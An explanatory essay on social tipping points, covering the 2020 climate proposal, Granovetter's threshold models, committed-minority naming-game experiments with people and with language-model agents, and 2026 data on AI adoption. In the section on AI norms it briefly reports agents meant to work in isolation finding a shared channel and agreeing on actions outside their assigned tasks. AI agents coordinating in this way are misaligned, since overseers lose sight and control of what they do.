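# Social tipping points: the climate concept and its use for AI norms and adoption

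## What the 2020 climate paper proposed

A social tipping point is a threshold in a social system past which a small further change sets off self-reinforcing change that is hard to reverse. The system is usually pictured as a ball resting in a valley. In *Positive tipping points*, Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025) explain that balancing feedbacks, which counteract disturbances, keep the ball in place, while self-reinforcing feedbacks, in which change causes more change of the same kind, push it outwards. When the push becomes stronger than the resistance, the ball rolls into the next valley, where new balancing feedbacks hold it. In a car market that has gone electric, charging stations and industry lobby groups provide these new balancing feedbacks.

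The idea began in social science. Morton Grodzins in 1957 and Thomas Schelling in 1971 described American neighbourhoods that went from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white share passed a certain level. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) made the phrase popular, and climate scientists adopted it a few years later (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025, *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*). *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues, 2020) reviews the definition of a climate tipping element: a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, that changes qualitatively once a control variable such as global mean temperature crosses a critical value. Researchers then applied the concept to society again, asking whether people could deliberately tip social systems fast enough to stabilise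 the climate. Writers on artificial intelligence now use the same language for sudden shifts in the adoption of AI, in public opinion about its risks and in developers' safety norms.

### The problem and the definitions

*Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050* (Otto, Donges and colleagues, 2020) starts with how fast emissions must fall to limit warming to 1.5 °C. The world would have to halve its carbon emissions every decade and reach net zero around 2050. Halving them in ten years means a fall of about 7% a year, but they were still rising by up to 2% a year. Neither the Second World War nor the collapse of communism brought emissions down that fast. Carbon pricing covered only 15% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2017 and had achieved little.

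Otto and colleagues therefore looked for places where a small push has a large effect. One of their historical examples is Martin Luther. The new printing presses spread his writings among a public ready for them, which led to Protestant churches across the world. A more recent example is government support for renewable energy through tariffs, subsidies and mandates. The market grew, which made the technology cheaper, and lower prices made the market grow further.

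The proposal uses three main terms. A social tipping element is a part of society, such as the financial market or the system of norms, that people can tip past a threshold. A social tipping intervention is a deliberate action meant to tip such an element. The control parameter is the quantity whose slow change brings the element to its threshold. For energy production, it is the relative price of fossil-free energy.

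A part of society counts as a tipping element for decarbonisation if it meets two criteria. First, the drivers of its state must combine into a single control parameter, and a small step past that parameter's critical value must lead, after some time, to a qualitative change in the rate of greenhouse gas emissions. Second, the human interventions that produce the small step must be identifiable. For a qualifying element to be considered further, it should take no more than about 15 years to trigger the tipping, and the effect on the whole system should be visible within about 30. The intervention and its foreseeable effects must also be compatible with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, because abrupt social change has often come with unrest, war or collapse.

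### From 207 suggestions to six elements

To collect candidates from experts, Otto and colleagues sent an online survey to more than 1,000 people working on climate change and sustainability. The 133 who completed it suggested 207 tipping elements and interventions. Seventeen experts were then invited to a workshop to choose the most promising, and the paper's co-authors searched the literature for evidence on those. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and unrepresentative, with too many researchers and too many people from the Global North. Most respondents also named interventions, although the survey had asked for elements and supplied a written definition.

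The 207 answers fell into 12 groups. The largest group, enforcement of climate policy, had 42 answers but is not among the final six elements, while education is included with only five. The final list therefore reflects the workshop's judgement and the available literature more than how often respondents gave each answer. The table lists the six elements and the respondents' confidence in each.

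| Social tipping element | Control parameter | Intervention | Estimated time to trigger | Confidence (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy production and storage | Relative price of fossil-free energy | Subsidy programmes; decentralised production | 10–20 years; under 10 years | 3.8 |
| Human settlements | Demand for fossil-free technology | Carbon-neutral cities | About 10 years | 3.7 |
| Financial market | Profitability of fossil fuel extraction | Divestment | Possibly hours | 3.6 |
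| Norms and values | Perception of fossil fuels as immoral | Public recognition that fossil fuels are immoral | 30–40 years | 3.0 |
| Education | Awareness of climate change and its impacts | Climate education and engagement | 10–20 years | 3.2 |
| Information feedback | Number of products and services disclosing their carbon emissions | Emission disclosure | A few years | 3.0 |

The confidence scores measure how sure respondents were that the tipping would happen and would contribute substantially to rapid and complete decarbonisation by 2050. A score of 3 means "rather uncertain" and 4 means "rather confident". None of the six elements reached 4, so the people who nominated them saw them as possibilities.

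Norms and values fit poorly in the list. A social norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave, upheld by approval and disapproval, and changing this one is estimated to take 30 to 40 years, at least double the paper's own limit of 15. Otto and colleagues reply in part that the change began long ago, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already existed for three decades. Their main precedent is the abolition of slavery. The English movement began in 1772, and Britain ended its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in its empire in 1833, but the international trade only began to shrink around the middle of the century. It then fell quickly, with 71% fewer enslaved people landed in the 1850s than in the 1840s. The case fits the pattern of a long build-up and a sudden drop, but it took longer than the first filter allows.

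For most of the 12 groups, the experts described the critical threshold in words rather than numbers. Norms would tip when the view of fossil fuels as immoral had spread "from the minority to the majority of key actors". Settlements would tip when fossil-free technology became the first choice for new construction. The paper's numbers come from other literature: a market share of 17 to 20% for new technologies and business solutions, 9% of investors in a simulation of financial markets, and a committed minority of roughly 25% in an experiment on social conventions. Nobody had measured any of these in the system to which the paper applies them. Energy is the exception, because its threshold is a price comparison that one can look up.

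### A test for tipping points

In 2026, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, a review of how different disciplines use the term "tipping point". They require self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the system tends to stay in its new state after the original push has gone. If any of these is weak or absent, they call the change an important transition instead of a tipping point.

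Feedback alone is common, and most of it tips nothing. What counts is its strength, which Abrams and colleagues express as the loop gain, g:

change at t+1 = g × change at t

Suppose the gain is 0.8, so that one household's solar panels lead on average to 0.8 further installations, each of which leads to another 0.8, and so on. The successive rounds add 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. The feedback multiplies the original change by five, and then the process stops. With a gain of 1.1, the rounds add 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on. The tenth round after the first installation adds 2.6 and the fiftieth adds 117, and the total keeps growing until roofs run out or some balancing feedback pulls the gain back below 1. The tipping point is where the gain reaches 1. A control parameter, such as the price of panels, matters because it changes the gain. If panels get cheaper,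 each installation leads more neighbours to install their own.

Under the formula, a gain of 0.9 makes the total effect 10 times the first push, and a gain of 0.95 makes it 20 times, so a large response to a small intervention does not show that a system has tipped. For example, according to figures that Abrams and colleagues cite, 1 °C of Arctic warming melts enough sea ice to add a further 0.3 to 0.5 °C, because dark water absorbs more sunlight. If these figures are treated as a loop gain of 0.3 to 0.5, the feedback would raise an initial 1 °C of warming to a total of between 1.4 and 2 °C, where it would stop.

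A system can cross a threshold when slowly changing conditions remove its old stable state, when conditions change faster than it can adjust, or when a chance shock pushes it out of a weakly stable state. Only slow change produces the standard warning sign, increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances. Abrams and colleagues rate thresholds in social systems as the weakest kind they compare, because people can see a threshold coming and move it.

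Some tipped systems are harder to reverse than others. A lake that fertiliser has turned murky stays murky until the inflow drops far below the level that caused the change. People stay on a communication platform because their contacts are there, but they can leave if they coordinate. A system can count as tipped even if outsiders could restore it with effort, but not if it would return to its earlier state on its own.

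It is less clear how strictly to apply the test. Abrams and colleagues say smartphone adoption was not a tipping point because it lacked a sharp threshold. But they also recommend placing systems on a spectrum, and they cite an S-shaped adoption curve as evidence that electric cars show threshold behaviour. That is weak evidence, because the same curve appears when a product spreads steadily by word of mouth and the market fills up.

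Of the six elements proposed in 2020, energy best meets this test. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of cumulative capacity since the 1970s, which is a measured self-reinforcing feedback, and the price of fossil fuels is a natural threshold. By 2025, Alkemade and colleagues judged that solar and wind power had passed their tipping points globally, and that electric cars had done so in leading markets, including Norway around 2012. Global totals can hide large differences between countries, however, and China accounted for 65% of the solar capacity added in 2024.

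Financial markets can change quickly, but the change may not last. Otto and colleagues caution that fast market trends rarely change a society unless slower institutions change too, and that otherwise the system may swing back and forth between old and new. They give the example of the German energy transition, which drew on the change in public opinion after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident and later faded for lack of sustained support.

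Most of the evidence on education, settlements and information is about the size of an intervention's direct effect. A two-year campaign in five Italian cities cut the emissions of 247 participating families by 7 to 30%. Communities with plans for zero emissions cut their emissions per person by 32% in 14 years, which is less than 3% a year. These results are respectable, but they do not show that the change then spread by itself, so we cannot tell whether the gain was above or below 1.

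### Objections and replies

In the earliest published criticism, *Letter in response to Otto et al (2020)*, Smith, Christie and Willis pointed out that all the proposed interventions need radical action by national or local government. They argued that the paper had the order wrong and that government intervention is a result of social transformation, since politicians feel bold enough to act only after social movements have built a broad coalition and reached a critical mass. They also objected to Otto and colleagues' comparison of social change to an epidemic, in which a single contact can pass on the infection. Costly or risky behaviour usually spreads by complex contagion, where people want to see several others they trust do it before they join in. It therefore spreads through tight local clusters, and wide exposure is less effective.

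Otto, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to Smith et al*, conceded most of this. They agreed that coalitions have to form before governments move, and they welcomed the model of complex contagion but asked for more data on it. They maintained, however, that investors, homeowners, business managers and teachers can also start a radical change. They also noted that more than 90% of respondents in most European countries already accepted that the climate was changing and that human activity was a cause, yet national governments had still been largely ineffective. Even a complete shift in opinion may therefore leave policy unchanged.

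Events in Germany are relevant to both sides of this exchange. Winkelmann and colleagues report that the share of Germans naming the environment as an important problem rose from about 5% in autumn 2018 to between 40 and 60% a year later, during the Fridays for Future school strikes. The share had rarely passed 10% since 2000. The country's first federal climate law followed this rise in concern, which is the order Smith and colleagues would expect. But the pandemic arrived within months, and Winkelmann and colleagues could not tell whether it had pushed the issue aside. They were right to present the case as a potential tipping process, because a one-year rise does not show whether the change will last.

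Other critics doubt the concept itself. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, had already warned that the many uses of the term hid differences between natural and social systems, and Milkoreit later wrote about its overuse in *Social tipping points everywhere?* Kopp and colleagues go further, arguing that a label covering ocean currents, food waste and social cohesion explains little about any of them. Social changes that look abrupt often have roots going back decades, and only historians can tell afterwards whether they were irreversible. Even Schelling's neighbourhoods are in dispute, since later data do not clearly fit the model. Whether a tipping point is "positive" also depends on the speaker. In 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure on fossil fuels might reach a tipping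 point with irreversible consequences. Kopp and colleagues would prefer the term "leverage points" for places where a directed intervention has large effects. At the least, they ask writers to make clear whether they are using a figure of speech or claiming that a change involves feedback, abruptness and irreversibility.

Timothy Lenton, who helped to bring tipping points into climate science, objected that Kopp's paper misrepresented efforts by him and others to clarify the term, according to Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*. Abrams and colleagues, including Milkoreit and Steven Smith, the lead author of the 2020 letter, gave a more substantial answer with their proposed test. It addresses the complaint about vagueness by giving people grounds to reject a claimed tipping point. It cannot stop anyone from using the term loosely, and it leaves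 open how many of the social cases in the literature would pass. In *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping*, Eker, Wilson and colleagues (2023) sorted 36 articles and found that they leaned towards narrative evidence and paid much more attention to feedbacks that help the desired change than to those that oppose it. A moral campaign against fossil fuels, for instance, wins converts through conformity but also provokes polarisation and resistance from industry. An analyst who counts only the converts will overestimate the loop gain, g, possibly enough to see a tipping point where none exists.

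The most technical objection is to the 2020 paper's first criterion, a single control parameter. Winkelmann and colleagues, including Jonathan Donges, who also co-wrote the Otto paper, found that social tipping can rarely be traced to a single parameter. Smoking, for example, declined through a combination of taxes, advertising rules, public information and changing manners. They therefore proposed a definition that does not require a single driver, and accepted that a social system may have no well-defined threshold on any one indicator. Unlike ice sheets, people can also create new feedbacks after a threshold has passed.

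Abrams and colleagues reply that thresholds still exist but have more dimensions than the word "point" suggests. Suppose each new owner of a product shows it to k people, each of whom buys it with probability p. The loop gain is then k × p, and the system tips when it exceeds 1, which takes more than ten contacts at a probability of 10%, or more than twenty at 5%. With two parameters the threshold is a curve, with three it is a surface, and with n it has n − 1 dimensions. Abrams and colleagues list six parameters for electric cars, including the price gap, the density of charging stations and the price of petrol. Dense charging can make up for weak subsidies, and vice versa.

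Having six control parameters makes the concept easier to defend but less useful. Policymakers could have tracked a single parameter. With six, a percentage quoted as "the" tipping point means little without the other five values, and anyone whose forecast fails can blame a parameter that nobody was tracking. Winkelmann and colleagues do allow that one parameter may be enough in experiments on social conventions. There, the size of the committed minority, the members who keep to an alternative whatever the others do, may by itself explain whether the group tips.

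## How a committed minority can overturn a convention

A minority can overturn a convention only if one person's action changes what others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard model of how this happens. It covers choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person finds it worthwhile to act too. Instigators have a threshold of 0 and will act alone. In a riot, cautious people have high thresholds because the police are less likely to arrest any one member of a large crowd.

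### A crowd of 100

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, the number of rioters they must see before joining in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2. This cascade, in which each visible act leads others to follow, continues until all 100 are rioting.

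If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else has a threshold low enough to follow, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

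The general rule is:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd acting at time t, and F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r. The process stops where F(r) = r. The slope of F is the number of people each new participant brings in, which is the loop gain, g. In the first crowd, every newcomer brings in exactly one more, so the gain is 1 throughout, and a single gap in the thresholds stops the chain.

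Two crowds with the same average threshold can end up with very different numbers of rioters. Real thresholds probably cluster around a typical value, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25 and changed only its spread. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, the riot settles at six people or fewer, but just above that value nearly everyone joins. A wider spread gives more people the low thresholds needed to start a cascade. At the critical spread, the gain at about six rioters reaches 1, meaning that each additional rioter brings in about one more.

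For the same reason, average opinion is a poor predictor of tipping. In an extreme case from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), every member of a group has a threshold of 1, so all are eager to act but nobody goes first. Chance matters too. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, 37% will contain no instigator. Another 14% will contain one instigator and nobody ready to follow, so more than half of the crowds will produce at most one rioter.

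The model probably exaggerates this fragility, since it assumes that people know their thresholds exactly and never act early or late. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of acting that rises as the number of people already acting approaches the threshold. With an average error rate of only 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone usually acted early enough to keep the cascade going. A few people who act early can also start a cascade in a group with no instigators. But even in this version, groups can remain stuck in a state that most members want to leave.

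### The naming game and the 25% figure

A convention, such as driving on the left, is a behaviour that people follow because others follow it and they benefit from doing the same. Researchers study conventions with the naming game. Two players see the same object, and each proposes a name without knowing the other's choice. They gain if the names match and lose if they differ, and then each meets another partner. Groups usually settle on one name, even though nobody is rewarded for group-wide agreement.

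In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues used this game to look for a critical mass, the smallest committed minority that can overturn an established convention. Their result is the source of the "roughly 25%" in the 2020 climate paper. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Players named a pictured face, earning money if their name matched their partner's and losing money if it didn't. They saw only their own and their partners' choices, and did not know the group's size. Once each group had a convention, the experimenters added confederates who proposed the same alternative name in every round. Confederates made up 15 to 35% of the group, depending on the trial.

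A somewhat larger minority can be much more likely to win converts. Suppose players remember their last 12 partners and use whichever name most of them used. If 15% of partners use the new name, a player will find it in the majority of those 12 encounters about 0.07% of the time. If 25% do, the figure is about 1.4%, some twenty times higher. Every player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so the change reinforces itself. But converts keep meeting people who use the old name and may switch back. The convention tips when players switch to the new name faster than they switch back. This model fitted the players' behaviour well when it assumed memories of 9 to 13 interactions, and it correctly predicted 80% of their choices.

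In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with minorities of 25 to 31%, most of the other players adopted it every time. Between 72 and 100% did so with minorities of 25 to 27%, and all of them did at 31%. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

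With ten groups, the experiment could locate the threshold only roughly. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as universal, because the critical mass in their model depends on how much people remember. It is smaller when they recall fewer than five interactions, but stays well below half even when they recall more than 100. The *Supplementary Materials* to the experiment (2018) add that any member of a group could meet any other, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Each group also had a fixed number of confederates, so the experiment did not test whether the new name would last if they were removed. It probably would have, since by then people had to use it to match the others.

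### How far the figure extends

A later review seems to confirm the number. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) compared results from 13 papers and found average tipping points of 24% of the population in models and 27% in empirical cases, with a range from 10 to 43%. Its co-authors include Ilona Otto and Jonathan Donges, who led the 2020 climate paper.

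But the review defines the tipping point as the share of people who have adopted a new norm when adoption is accelerating fastest. That share includes converts, whereas the 25% in the naming game counts only the confederates. If a group starts with 5% committed members and adoption accelerates fastest at 25%, its tipping point would be 25% by the review's measure, but its critical mass would be 5% or less by the naming game's. The review's data also include the experiment by Centola and colleagues, so the agreement partly comes from counting the same result twice.

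The results also vary a good deal. Everall and colleagues compared 86 results, but their averages of about 25% cover only the 59 that ended with a majority adopting the new norm. In some of the others, adoption accelerated at around a quarter of the population and then stalled. Among the empirical cases that did tip, only 36% had done so by the time adoption reached 25%. A new norm's spread to a quarter of a population therefore does not guarantee that the rest will adopt it.

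Estimates from outside the laboratory vary much more. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites figures of 30 to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership and as little as 0.3% for some changes in language and society. The minority's own effect is hard to isolate in such cases. For one study of norm change over centuries, for example, Everall and colleagues list both institutional policy and committed activists among the main causes.

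A committed minority that fails to overturn a convention in an afternoon's experiment might succeed in a year. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed agents who move around a network while ordinary agents copy the local majority. In many versions of the model, the whole population eventually converted, and the size of the minority affected only how long that took. This outcome is less surprising than it sounds, because the committed agents never give up and nobody defends the old convention with equal determination.

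### Incentives and identity

The naming game makes switching easy, since neither name is better and the only penalty is the loss from a mismatch. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied a harder case, in which members' preferences gradually moved away from the existing norm and each member had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for acting differently from the others. In 96% of these experimental societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. Everall and colleagues explain in an earlier manuscript of their review that the experimenters could move the threshold by changing the penalty for failing to coordinate or the personal benefit of change.

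In some of the experiments, participants chose the penalty for nonconformity. They set it too high, and norms that harmed the group persisted. This is a more serious problem for reformers than an unlucky gap in a crowd's thresholds, because the group itself creates the obstacle. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and more averse to conformity than others.

The effect of an intervention also depends on people's incentives. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) uses a threshold model of environmental norms and finds that the same intervention can tip a population, have little effect or provoke a backlash. Tipping is more likely when adoption costs are low and when people are uncomfortable being better off than others. Widespread self-interest makes it less likely.

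Group identity is a further obstacle. Ehret and colleagues tested its effect online with groups of 35 in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022). Everall and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a new norm may fail to spread by itself, even after a targeted intervention, when people connect a norm with their own group. In the threshold model, identity raises some people's thresholds because giving up the norm also means breaking with the group. It may also make them less responsive to adopters outside their group. Neither effect can occur in a naming game between anonymous strangers.

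### Populations of language models

Since 2024 researchers have run the naming game with AI agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2018 experiment, built populations of 24 agents from copies of a single language model. In each round the program paired two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list. A match added 100 points and a mismatch subtracted 50. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, its score and its last five interactions, but did not mention a wider population. The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024.

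With ten letters to choose from, every population reached a consensus, and all but those built on the oldest model did so within 15 rounds. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. In a test with only Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 first chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third interaction they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they responded to mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated across the population, this asymmetry made M the stronger convention.

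The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and introduced agents that always used the other. The critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, a majority. It took more committed agents to overturn a strong convention than a weak one. One population of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents. The figures for different models are not strictly comparable, because the researchers tested one model with a larger population and a shorter memory.

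Critics argued that these results might only reflect data leakage, meaning that the models had already learned the game and its outcomes from published research. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), pointing to the collective bias and to tipping points that they say match human experiments and theory. The claim about tipping points is too generous, since 2% and 67% both lie far outside the 10 to 40% that theory predicts. However, this mismatch counts against the critics, because a model that was repeating the literature would be expected to tip near 25%.

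In September 2026, three of the same researchers and two new colleagues measured the effect systematically in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They tested four open-weight models, including one from DeepSeek, on sets of eight words, such as names of emotions, and estimated the critical mass for replacing each word with each of the others. The estimates come from a mathematical model of large populations, which reproduced the thresholds in direct simulations. The table gives results for agents based on the DeepSeek model. Roman numerals stand for the emotion words.

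| Established convention | Challenger | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| VI | V | 3% |
| V | VI | Over 63% |
| V | I | 21% |
| I | V | 29% |
| VIII | II | None needed |
| II | VIII | No size is enough |

Overturning convention V takes almost two thirds of the population when the challenger is convention VI, but about a fifth when it is convention I. The agents, their memories and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so a critical mass is defined only for a pair of conventions and a direction of change, not for a population or a single convention. Flint and colleagues also found that some changes are easier by indirect routes, so a convention with a high threshold against a direct challenge may not be secure.

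The human experiment could not show this because it used names that players had no reason to prefer, and each group faced only one challenger. Its 25% is best understood as the critical mass for two roughly equal options. When one option is easier, more familiar or more attractive, the threshold should be lower for switching to it and higher for switching away from it. Groups of people may be less lopsided than these groups of agents, which are copies of a single model. The models in both studies are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, whose thresholds may be quite different.

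### From names to norms about AI

Some questions about AI resemble a naming game. A label for AI-generated images, for example, is more useful the more publishers adopt it, and most of them may not care which label becomes the standard. A committed minority that always used the same label could plausibly tip the rest into adopting it. Populations of AI agents that have to coordinate with each other resemble a naming game even more closely. Flint and colleagues mention a case in which agents that were supposed to work in isolation discovered a shared channel, developed conventions within hours and agreed within days on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

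Most human norms about AI also depend on approval and disapproval. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use this dependence to distinguish norms from mere conventions. A student who admits to using a chatbot risks a teacher's disapproval as well as a failure to coordinate. The experiment in which people set excessive penalties for nonconformity is a better guide to such cases than the naming game.

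The players in a naming game also all want to agree on a name. An employer who saves money by automating a job and the worker who loses it have conflicting interests, and coordination cannot make them equally happy with either outcome. Developers that each gain by cutting safety work, whatever their rivals do, are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each has a reason to break a norm of caution even when all the others follow it. In these situations, a minority can stay committed indefinitely without giving anyone else a reason to join.

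The 2018 experiment also leaves out differences in power and the losses that change can bring. Its confederates had the same influence as any other player, while a government or a large AI company can change the options for everybody. Players who switch to a new name lose a few matches at most, but a company that delays a product could lose its lead, and someone who refuses to use AI at work could lose their job. Centola and colleagues added a bias towards the established convention to their model and found that the critical mass rose only slightly. But that bias represents caution among people who still gain by matching each other, so the result is weak evidence about people who would lose from the change itself.

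Who knows whom can matter as much as the total number of adopters. In another of Granovetter's examples, someone with a 50% threshold for joining a riot sees 48 of 100 people rioting and stays out. If 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of them are rioting, and each friend counts twice, the share appears to be 63 out of 120, or 52.5%. The person then joins. Supporters of a new norm about AI who mostly know each other may therefore convert their own circle quickly but have little effect elsewhere.

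Survey results are the easiest figures to mistake for a critical mass. A respondent who favours strict rules for AI has stated an opinion once, without giving anything up, whereas the confederates in the naming game used the new name in every round, with every partner, however often they failed to match.

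## AI adoption and public opinion on AI risk

Use of AI and alarm about it both grew in 2026, and commentators have described each as a tipping point. The adoption data are better because several organisations ask people and firms the same question every few weeks or months. Pollsters often ask about AI risk but rarely repeat a question.

### What drives adoption and what slows it

Adoption could reinforce itself in several ways. Revenue from more customers funds more research and computing capacity, which makes AI better and cheaper and attracts still more customers. Software companies build products around AI, which makes it more useful, just as charging stations make electric cars more useful. People also feel they have to keep up when they see colleagues or rival firms using AI.

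The best evidence is on colleagues. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used activity logs to follow Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when the company offered them agents that write and run code from typed instructions. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used one of these agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none had. The odds were 82% higher for engineers whose direct manager used it.

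With these odds, the loop gain, g, could be above or below 1, depending on how likely engineers are to try the tool without their colleagues' influence. Suppose ten out of 40 engineers use the tool, and each of the other 30 would otherwise have a 2% chance of trying it in any week. Raising the odds by 216% increases that chance to about 6%. Over 16 weeks, the ten users would bring in about 11 extra people, for a gain of 1.1. If the starting chance is 1%, they would bring in about seven, for a gain of 0.7. Both results assume that colleagues' use caused the whole difference. Murphy-Hill and colleagues adjusted for the division and the week, but teammates may also adopt the tool because they share a project that suits it.

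People who try a tool may not keep using it. Engineers who had already used Copilot in their code editors were more likely than others to try the new agent, but less likely to use it regularly in the first two weeks. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw most engineers' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's competing agent, and move them to Copilot CLI. An employer can therefore reverse the adoption of a particular product, even if many colleagues use it. Employers also influence AI use in general. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, cites research in which employers' encouragement substantially raised use and their restrictions were a leading barrier for non-users.

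Falling cost probably drives AI adoption less than it drove the adoption of solar panels. Many AI tools are already free or cheap, and most businesses that do not use AI say it does not apply to their operations, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Lower prices will not lead those businesses to adopt it. Cost matters more for heavy users. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite an estimate that one Meta employee's use over 30 days could have cost more than $1.4 million.

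Competitive pressure to adopt AI should depend on whether AI gives rivals an advantage. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years, which suggests that this pressure has been weak so far. But the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, so the pressure may grow.

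Other forces work against adoption. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on generative AI for some or all of their students, Education Week reported. Opposition to data centres is a balancing feedback in the strict sense, because more AI use requires more data centres, which create more opponents. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. If such defeats make computing power scarce, prices will rise and adoption will slow, but usage figures do not yet show a slowdown.

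### A threshold or an S-curve?

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, an average of about 2.5 percentage points a quarter. The two largest rises, of 3.9 points each, came in the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, so growth was no faster at the end than a year earlier. A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), reports that the share of employed adults who use it at work rose from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period, after a small dip at the start.

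Much of this use is light. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of users use generative AI every week but only a quarter use it daily. It also notes that one survey found a fall in use at work, while two others did not. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged an hour and a half of use a week.

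The longest series on firms comes from the US Census Bureau. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The figure then jumped to about 18% after the Bureau changed its question from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in any business function, so the jump could be mistaken for a tipping point. In October 2026 the Bureau also replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey to comply with an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*), but this made little difference to the results.

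Growth did speed up between the two changes. Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so an average of six fortnightly surveys covers the full panel. The Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* average 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3% over successive twelve-week periods between November 2025 and early October 2026. Percentage growth per twelve weeks therefore rose from 6% to 10% and then 12%, whereas on a simple S-curve it is fastest at the start and then slows.

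This acceleration is weak evidence of a threshold. If the share of firms using AI grew by 12% every twelve weeks, it would grow by 64% in a year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports growth of 68% in the year to September 2025 under the older, narrower question, so adoption was already growing about this fast. AI models also improved greatly during 2026, and better products would speed adoption even if firms ignored what others were doing.

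Businesses also expected the growth, which they probably would not have done if adoption had crossed a threshold. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Six months after those surveys, 21 to 25% were using it. Outside observers have predicted adoption less accurately. In September 2025, a widely seen chart showed AI use falling among companies with 250 or more employees, which suggested that adoption had peaked, but the share of such companies using AI rose from about 30 to 40% during 2026.

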